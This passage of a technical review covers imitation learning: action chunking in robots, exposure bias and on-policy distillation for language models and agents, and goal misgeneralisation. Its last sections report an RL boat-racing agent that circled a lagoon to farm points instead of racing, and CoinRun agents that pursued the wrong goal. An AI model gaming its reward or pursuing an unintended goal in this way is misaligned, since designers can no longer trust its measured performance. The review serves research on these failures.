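Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding errors directly on the table-leg task. With 100 demonstrations from the plain program, chunks of four actions worked best, which supports Zhang and colleagues' account. With 200 or more, single actions worked best, and going up to 1,000 had little further effect on which length was best. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections per round, shifted the results only slightly in favour of shorter chunks for the plain program. For the program with hidden behaviour, the corrections made no noticeable difference, presumably because they contained the same hidden behaviour.

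If missing memory is the cause, giving the policy more images should remove the need for chunks. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best chunk length was six actions when the policy received two images, and one or two actions when it received 16 or 20. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden behaviour, the best policy with a long memory and short chunks succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two images.

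They also tested two tasks on real two-armed robots, with 20 trials for each setting. In one, the robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle. In the other, it had to slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip.

| Images the policy sees | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions per look | Paper, 2 actions per look | Paper, 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
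| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

The reversal between the first two rows is good evidence that memory and chunking can substitute for each other, but the evidence that long memory is better overall is weaker. The best results with 8 images were 90% and 85%, compared with 75% and 80% with 2 images, and with 20 trials these differences could be due to chance. Success also fell when the policy was given 12 images. More inputs need more data, and de Haan and colleagues found that extra history can lead a clone to copy the wrong cues.

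Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 runs or fewer in their tool-hanging test, and at that scale Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks helped without any hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest a second possible reason, which is that the expert program succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs could have made the actions in those runs depend on more than the current state. They tested the effect of compounding errors on only one task, so the relative importance of the two causes may differ on other tasks.

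Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reached a mixed conclusion in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* According to Zeng and colleagues, they also found that chunking helps a policy copy experts who use memory, but they identified two other benefits. First, chunking reduces compounding errors. A policy that always acts on a slightly old observation can often achieve the same reduction, because its latest errors take longer to influence its choices. Second, a chunking policy learns to predict actions from observations at several delays, which may make it more robust, much as combining several models does.

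### Do small errors die out?

Zhang and colleagues assume that deviations shrink at a steady rate while a chunk of actions runs. In the preprint *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026), an independent researcher, checked this assumption state by state in twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

At each state, Goyal added a random error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured the deviation from the original run over the next 24 steps. Each state was tested with eight random errors, usually about as large as a trained policy's typical error. A state counted as stable if the fitted trend showed the deviation at least halving over those steps, and as unstable if it showed the deviation at least doubling. Either trend also had to be distinguishable from statistical noise. All other states counted as unresolved.

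Depending on the task and the source of the states, between 0% and 5.5% were stable and between 3% and 31% were unstable. The rest, at least two thirds in every case, were unresolved. Over the first 8 steps alone, between 40% and 85% were unstable. Deviations typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

Goyal also let the trained policy choose a new action after every step. This often prevented clear growth in the deviation but rarely made it shrink. There were almost no states where the error grew during a chunk but died out when the policy replanned after every step. Goyal suggests training policies explicitly to recover, since cloning had not reliably taught them to do so.

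These measurements cast doubt on the assumption that errors die out quickly, but they do not show that most states are unstable. A system that removed 2% of a deviation at each step would be stable by Zhang and colleagues' definition, yet 62% of the deviation would remain after 24 steps and Goyal would class it as unresolved. Zhang and colleagues' definition also allows a deviation to grow at first, through the constant M. If the actions specify movements relative to the current position, the deviation may level off simply because one wrong movement shifts the rest of the path by a fixed amount. Goyal injected one error at a time and did not test how chunk length affected success, so the results do not establish which chunk length is best.

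### Corrections and reward after cloning

A robot that practises can find out which of its errors matter on its own hardware. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learns from such practice. It is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Developers first train the model on demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network learns from the outcomes of these runs to estimate how close the robot is to finishing successfully. Actions that improve this estimate more than expected receive a "good" label, and so do the human corrections. The model trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, and always receives the "good" label in operation. Training still means predicting recorded actions, but a reward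 for finishing the task determines which of them the robot should reproduce. The lower bound for learning from expert recordings alone does not apply to this stage, because the robot adds new data from its own runs.

Physical Intelligence tested the system on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It reported that the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

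## 2015 to 2026: language models that must continue from their own mistakes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment adds that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of example answers, so it is a form of behavioural cloning. Every prediction in training follows text by the example's author, but when the model is used, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

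Foster and colleagues' log-loss theorem implies that copying of this kind need not get worse as the output gets longer, if the model can represent the policy it copies. A small model often can't represent the policy of a much larger one.

### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Language researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to other people's text. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. At each position in a training sentence, the model receives either the true previous word or its own guess, chosen at random, and guesses become more frequent as training goes on.

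The target is still the next word of the recorded sentence, which may no longer fit what the model has written. If the recorded sentence is "I have two dogs" and the model predicts "dogs" after "I have", the target for the following position is still "dogs", so the model learns to write "I have dogs dogs". Under DAgger, an expert would instead supply the word that should come after "I have dogs". A person once had to label every draft this way, but a stronger language model can now do it.

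### A constant error rate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that errors doom this way of generating text, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct. Halving e only doubles how long an answer can be for the same chance of being correct.

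The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, questions whether trained systems meet these assumptions. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

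Errors are not independent if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half the questions and has an error rate of 0.2% per token on the other half. The average rate is still 0.1%, but the model gets 57% of 1,000-token answers right and 50% of 10,000-token answers.

Repair matters even more. Suppose that once an answer has gone wrong, each further token has a probability r of bringing it back on track. The probability that the answer is on track after n tokens is then

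r/(e + r) + e(1 − e − r)ⁿ/(e + r),

which equals LeCun's formula when r is zero. With e = 0.1%, this gives:

| Chance of repair per token (r) | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 93.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Even a small chance of repair stops the decline towards zero. r depends on both the task and the model. A model can notice a slip in its working and redo the step before it gives a final answer, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't restore it. Miranda proposes checking which formula better fits data from real systems. LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason to measure recovery, but it gives little support to the claim that long answers must fail.

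### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a student model to copy text that its teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, which Sriraman and colleagues tested with noisy teachers, the student writes the text itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which credits DAgger as an inspiration, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point in the text.
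3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with high scores likelier and tokens with low scores less likely.

On average, these scores measure the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. If π_S(v) and π_T(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token v, it is

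KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ π_S(v) [log π_S(v) − log π_T(v)],

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If the student gives "add" a probability of 0.8 and "multiply" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.36. Writing "add" earns a score of −2.08 and writing "multiply" earns +1.50.

The divergence is "reverse" because the average uses the student's probabilities. Training on the teacher's text minimises the forward version, which uses the teacher's. The choice matters when the student cannot match everything the teacher does. If the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student always uses one of them, the reverse divergence is only 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite. The reverse version therefore lets a small student use just one good method, but it gives the student no direct signal about a good token it never writes.

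In one example, the student treated a question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the text before it.

Thinking Machines tested the method on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters (8B). Fine-tuning on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% by more fine-tuning would take about 2 million prompts:

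| Training after the first 400,000 prompts | AIME'24 | Teacher's computation (FLOPs) | Student's computation (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning, estimated | about 70% | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The saving in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) is about 9-fold if the teacher's written answers already exist, and about 30-fold if they don't. However, nobody ran the longer fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimated it by extending a trend, which might have flattened. Both routes also need the first 400,000 prompts, and including the compute for those gives a saving of roughly 4-fold on the same figures.

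The Qwen3 Technical Report compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from a model that scored 55.0%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. A reward for the final answer gives little information per attempt, whereas the teacher scores every token. But distillation first requires training a teacher that can do the task.

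### Handing over partway through a run

An agent that uses tools also changes things outside its own text, such as files. In each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, and the result of the command becomes part of the next state. A coding agent that edits the wrong file has to continue with both the altered code and a record of its mistaken reasoning.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far such agents stray from the expert they imitate. They ran two students trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the expert itself, 50 times each on ten programming problems. They used another network to turn the history at each turn into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30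 and then kept growing, while separate samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together. These results show that the states drifted apart, but not how much of the drift was harmful, since two sound ways of fixing a bug also produce different histories.

Their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, collects training runs as follows:

1. Draw a turn at random between 0 and 30, and let the student work until then.
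2. Hand the run to the expert, with the history rewritten in the expert's usual format, and let it finish.
3. Run the project's tests, and discard the run if any fail.
4. Train the student on the expert's turns only.

The expert finishes the run, unlike in DAgger, so the tests can check the result. But the method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because only the expert's first turn starts from a state the student reached alone.

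Lauffer and colleagues evaluated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, in which the agent must write a patch that passes the project's tests. The student with 32 billion parameters had already trained on 2,000 runs by the expert:

| Further training of the 32B student | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
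| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| As above, but training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| As above, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The mixture of 1,922 runs did better than 3,000 full expert runs, so the model learned something from the corrections that it did not learn from copying more expert runs. The last row is more surprising, because repetitive runs, such as those that read files 20 times in a row, made up only 3.6% of the data and had all passed the tests. They would have counted as good examples under a reward based only on the final result.

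Handing over late seemed to help slightly more than handing over early. With equal amounts of data, corrections from turns 0–6 gave 31.0% and corrections from turns 16–30 gave 32.6%, a difference of eight issues.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to DAgger in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, treating each turn as one action. They chose at random whether the teacher or the student acted, and chose the teacher less often as training progressed.

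The teacher's early help addresses a weakness of on-policy distillation, in which a poor student soon gets stuck and the teacher is left assessing runs that have little chance of succeeding. The method also needs only the teacher's text, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which many providers of commercial models don't release.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. Training used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming issues, with another 100 held out for testing. The SWE-bench Verified scores cover the 466 tasks that would run on their system:

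| Training | 4B: SWE-Gym | 4B: SWE-bench Verified | 8B: SWE-Gym | 8B: SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| Mixture by turn | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

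The mixture by turn came first in every column. The differences on SWE-Gym are only a few tasks, but on SWE-bench Verified the mixture resolved about 17 or 18 more tasks than on-policy distillation at both model sizes, which is better evidence. The table is little help in judging reinforcement learning, because GRPO, which runs several attempts at a task and rewards those that beat the group's average, had only 293 training tasks. GRPO also provides no training signal when every attempt at a task fails, and the untrained students failed nearly all the time.

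Li, Qiang and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from correcting covariate shift. They measured the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher in states that the 4B student reached on its own. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the mixture, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect the rise if fine-tuning kept improving the student's imitation in states the teacher reached while neglecting those the student reached.

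### Early mistakes and the turns after them

LeCun's argument also depends on whether agents can repair their mistakes. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with tasks such as heating an egg. A program that knows the full state can compute the shortest route to completing the task from any point. The paper calls an action a pivotal mistake if it lengthens that route or makes the task impossible.

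Three Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, attempted 140 tasks each. Of their 262 failures, 155 contained a pivotal mistake. The first typically came at turn 8 to 12 of 30, and the models then spent the remaining 18 to 21 turns without recovering. He and colleagues replayed 72 of these failures by the 8B model, changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the run | Success |
|---|---|
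| None | 8% |
| Model tries again at the pivotal turn | 7% |
| Best action forced at some later turn | 17% |
| Best action forced at the pivotal turn | 59% |
| Mistake kept, best action forced at the next two turns | 58% |

Most of these errors were reversible, but the model rarely reversed them. LeCun's pessimism is therefore reasonably accurate for the untrained model on these tasks, though training might make the model reverse its errors more often.

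A common form of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with access to extra guidance, cut the overall failure rate from 79% to 56%, but the share of tasks that failed after a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% to 49%. The typical probability of repeating the original mistake dropped from 0.999 to almost zero. The best action became likelier, but its probability stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn. The student almost never tried that action, so training did little to reinforce it, which is the weakness of the reverse KL divergence.

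PivotOPD adds the missing examples:

1. The student attempts each task several times and receives a reward for the outcome.
2. A larger model reads the whole run, including its outcome, and names a better action at up to five turns.
3. Training makes the student's original response at those turns less likely, using the reverse divergence.
4. The larger model also names a recovery action for the next turn or two after the mistake.
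5. A copy of the student receives that action as a hint and writes out a response leading to it. The student then trains on this response without seeing the hint.

Because the hinted copy writes the response, the student can learn a recovery it would never have tried. Starting just after the same 72 mistakes, the untrained 8B model recovered 8% of the time, the model trained with standard on-policy distillation 20%, and the model trained with PivotOPD 73%. Without steps 4 and 5, the PivotOPD model recovered 46% of the time.

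He and colleagues compared whole-task success with 13 other training methods in ALFWorld, in a simulated shop called WebShop, and on questions that require a search engine. The table gives the scores for students with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7B / 8B | WebShop, 1.7B / 8B | Search questions, 1.7B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% / 21.3% | 4.6% / 7.0% | 25.6% / 18.4% |
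| On-policy self-distillation | 12.4% / 46.7% | 10.1% / 18.2% | 36.8% / 43.3% |
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 42.7% / 35.3% | 57.0% / 75.0% | 37.7% / 37.5% |
| Best of the 13 methods | 68.2% / 90.8% | 68.0% / 79.7% | 38.6% / 45.6% |
| PivotOPD | 73.7% / 93.0% | 76.6% / 81.9% | 44.5% / 47.4% |

In WebShop, a plain outcome reward did far better than self-distillation, and PivotOPD uses both. The evidence that recovery training raises overall success is mixed. In ALFWorld, the 1.7B student scored 72.5% without recovery training, after He and colleagues put more weight on preventing mistakes, and 73.7% with it. In a test without recovery training, PivotOPD raised another model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for standard on-policy distillation.

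### Asking a teacher about unfamiliar states

In on-policy training, the student generates its own partial solutions and learns from the teacher's guidance on how to continue them. That guidance may be poor when a partial solution is muddled, because a strong model rarely produces such text itself.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut off a student model's long answers at various points and let the teacher model finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was 2 points higher. They used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, which probably include many where the student had gone wrong, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly in typical answers. But training also worked best when answers were capped at 3,000 or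 7,000 tokens. Caps of 10,000 and 15,000 led to instability that began at the end of the answers and spread towards the start.

A higher-scoring teacher is not necessarily a better one either. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5B student with two different teachers. The first was a 1.5B model made by training the student further with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second was a 7B model that scored slightly higher than the first teacher, and the student learned nothing from it. When they used the 7B model to teach the improved 1.5B model, the improved model got worse, by about as much as when its teacher was its own earlier version. On-policy distillation rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong.

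The objection is serious, but it applies less to methods that limit how far the student can stray. Li, Zuo and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 answers written by the teacher, which made the two models behave more alike. The mixture by turn keeps early runs near states familiar to the teacher. Lauffer and colleagues use tests to discard the runs that the expert fails to rescue. In the 32B experiment, 62% of the mixed runs solved the problem, compared with 36% of the student's own, so the expert could still help from many of the states in which it took over.

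### Advice that stops at the next token

Jiang (2026) argues in *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* that even a teacher that always favoured the right next token might not teach a student to recover from mistakes. When the student has begun a wrong answer, the teacher may favour the token "Wait", which would begin a correction. But if the student wrote something else, the teacher's remaining scores apply only to the continuation of the wrong answer. The student may learn to write "Wait" without ever being shown what should follow.

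The usual update makes this worse by treating each token separately. Each token influences those after it, so to reduce the divergence over a whole answer, its score should include all the later tokens' scores. Most developers leave these out because the full sum is very noisy. In the worst case, its variance grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, compared with the square for separate scores. Restoring the sum would identify more accurately which tokens caused the divergence, but it still wouldn't show the student a successful recovery.

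After a correction, either the teacher or the student has to continue the run. In Jiang and colleagues' own method, Trajectory-Refined Distillation, the teacher rewrites the student's whole attempt, keeping the useful parts, and the student trains on the result. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, leave more of the work to the student. Their teacher reads a complete failed run, finds the earliest error and replaces only that step. The student continues from there, with up to five corrections per task, and the run is added to the training data only if it succeeds. Reinforcement learning then starts from just before the original error, with a bonus for making the teacher's correction. Lyu and colleagues report that a 7B student trained this way performed about as well as its 72B teacher across 12 benchmarks.

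They also prove that the student's errors grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but like DAgger's linear bound, this bound is useful only if the error rate is low in the states the student reaches by itself.

A teacher that reads the whole run may misidentify the decisive step. In ALFWorld tests by He and colleagues, teachers picked a turn no more than one turn away from the first pivotal mistake in 78% of cases on average, compared with about 31% for random guesses. A longer demonstration is not always better. In Li, Qiang and colleagues' comparison, letting the teacher finish the run gave lower scores than mixing by turn, even though the mixture labels each turn separately. A turn contains a complete piece of reasoning and a command, so a label for one shows the student much more of a correction than the single token "Wait" does.

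## 2016 to 2026: how copied and rewarded systems act in situations training missed

In an unfamiliar situation an agent may lose its skill, as when a car trained to copy human drivers drifts off the road and cannot get back. It may also stay skilful but pursue something its designer did not want. A wrong reward can cause this second failure, but so can a correct reward if the agent trains in too few situations.

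### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

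DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a payment along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, unless the payment for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, gives each state a number. Suppose Φ is the distance covered along the course and γ is 1. A boat that drives in a circle then loses as much as it gains and earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners paid again on every circuit.

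The boat was in a familiar situation, since it was playing the game it had trained on, and it scored well by the reward it received. The designers had not thought of its strategy. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, because nearly all people try to finish the race. An agent trained to copy them would probably have headed for the finish too, although compounding errors might have stopped it from getting there.

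### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

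The reward function would have scored these runs correctly, but the agent did not use it when choosing its actions. Training had adjusted a network to earn reward in the training levels, where "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. The resulting policy's behaviour in new levels depended on how the network extrapolated, just as a clone's does. The delivery robot from the first section would have the same problem if it learned from its reward with the corridor always clear and then stopped learning, because it would never have practised in any of the 15 states that include a crate.

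Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels:

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one candidate | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59% is only 3.63 percentage points above the figure in the first row, and the difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the right, so an agent can collect many coins without aiming for any. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

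ACE is a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. It compared images from 50 of the new levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by picking one of two pictures. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen candidate as its reward. It received no true rewards there, but it had practice that the standard agent lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of having the right goal.

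More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse in a maze game to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. The mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they spread the cheese over a larger region in training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

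Two further experiments show other ways for an aim to go wrong:

- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered.
- Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

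The CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward were a poor guide to its behaviour. Its training method used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest by the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so someone who inspected the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

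### Lost skill or wrong aim

To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues asked which of two explanations makes a recorded run τ more probable. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it was following some rule d without a goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules,

where η is the probability given to each reward or rule beforehand. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is on average the larger of the two.

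Researchers used a small grid to test a method that estimates the probability that a policy is pursuing a goal. One policy kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and the method gave it a probability of 99.99%. Another had memorised a route and acted randomly when it started elsewhere, and the method gave it 6.7%. In larger tasks, the method's sums have far too many terms to compute, so researchers usually judge by watching the agent.

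Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that has lost its skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. The argument is more convincing for an agent with many ways to affect the world than for a self-driving car, since an accident may already be the worst thing a car can cause.

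### Offline reinforcement learning against cloning

CoinRun agents practised in the game, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses only recordings, with a reward attached to each step. The learner estimates Q(s, a), here the total future reward after taking action a in state s, by repeatedly moving its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A recording contains no evidence about actions that nobody tried, and the maximum tends to pick out those whose value the network overestimates. Many methods therefore lower the estimates for actions that are missing from the data.

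The rewards let the learner combine the best parts of mediocre runs. Suppose two recorded runs pass through the same point. One gets there in 3 moves and takes 9 more to reach the goal, and the other takes 9 and then 3. With the delivery robot's reward of −1 per move and +10 for arriving, each run earns −2. A clone that copies the two equally often takes 12 moves on average. Offline reinforcement learning can join the two 3-move parts into a 6-move route that earns 4.

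Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning even when the recordings come from an expert, if only a few states are critical. In a critical state, only a particular action will do, while most other states allow many good actions. For example, when a robot crosses an open room towards a narrow door, most errors in the open room are harmless. A clone is trained to copy every step anyway, whereas rewards help offline reinforcement learning to concentrate on the door.

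They also proved that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy recordings can beat cloning on expert recordings, especially in long tasks. Noisy runs contain mistakes and their consequences, which expert runs leave out. Experiments with mazes, robot manipulation and Atari games supported the theory, and offline reinforcement learning showed clear gains when rewards were sparse or the data noisy. The advantage comes from extra information about recorded states and actions, so if no recording includes a crate in the corridor, neither learner has any evidence about what to do there.

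### New rules for language models

Language model developers can choose between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules changed after training. The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images.

In Chu and colleagues' card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time. The researchers also changed what the model saw, from black to red cards and from New York to other cities.

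Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation:

| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation by text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
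| Navigation by image, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation by image, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The card figures are shares of games solved, and the new-direction figures are shares of correct steps. In every row, reinforcement learning raised the score and fine-tuning lowered it. But in the image version of the card game, the fine-tuned model also did worse than the reinforcement-learning model under the training rules, so poor transfer does not explain the whole difference there.

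The rewarded model also benefited from retrying problems after a checking program reported what was wrong with its answer. With ten attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised the card score under new rules by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 with one attempt. Without fine-tuning beforehand, the model's answers were too disorganised for the checker to score, and every reinforcement learning run failed. After too much fine-tuning, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

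### Fixed prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found out what the fine-tuned models were doing when they failed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts used other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

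The fine-tuned models solved almost none of the renamed puzzles. Lin and colleagues then gave the models the new instructions but scored their answers by the old instructions. Success rose back to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied during training. The failure resembles the one in CoinRun, although these models were trained by copying demonstrations.

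The remedy was also similar. Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with random words in each training example, so that a model could only answer correctly by reading the instructions. Separately, they tried demonstrations that included written reasoning instead of the answer alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Moves renamed with random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Five cards |
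|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 71% | 1% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 90% | 26% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% | 93% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the model to follow new instructions, but it needed the reasoning to solve harder puzzles. Fine-tuning with both beat reinforcement learning on every test except the five-card game with Llama, where reinforcement learning scored 37% and fine-tuning 23%.

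The table is good evidence that fixed prompts caused much of the failure, because the first two rows differ only in the prompts. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning is as good as reinforcement learning. The main comparison includes no reinforcement learning with varied prompts. In Sokoban, the reinforcement learning model was rewarded for choosing the same move as an expert program, so it was learning to imitate too. And the written reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on each task.

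### Training length

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied transfer to other subjects rather than to new rules. They fine-tuned models on long mathematical reasoning generated by Qwen3-32B and tested them on programming and science as well as mathematics. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it followed instructions less well. Earlier researchers had reported the same pattern and concluded that fine-tuning transfers poorly.

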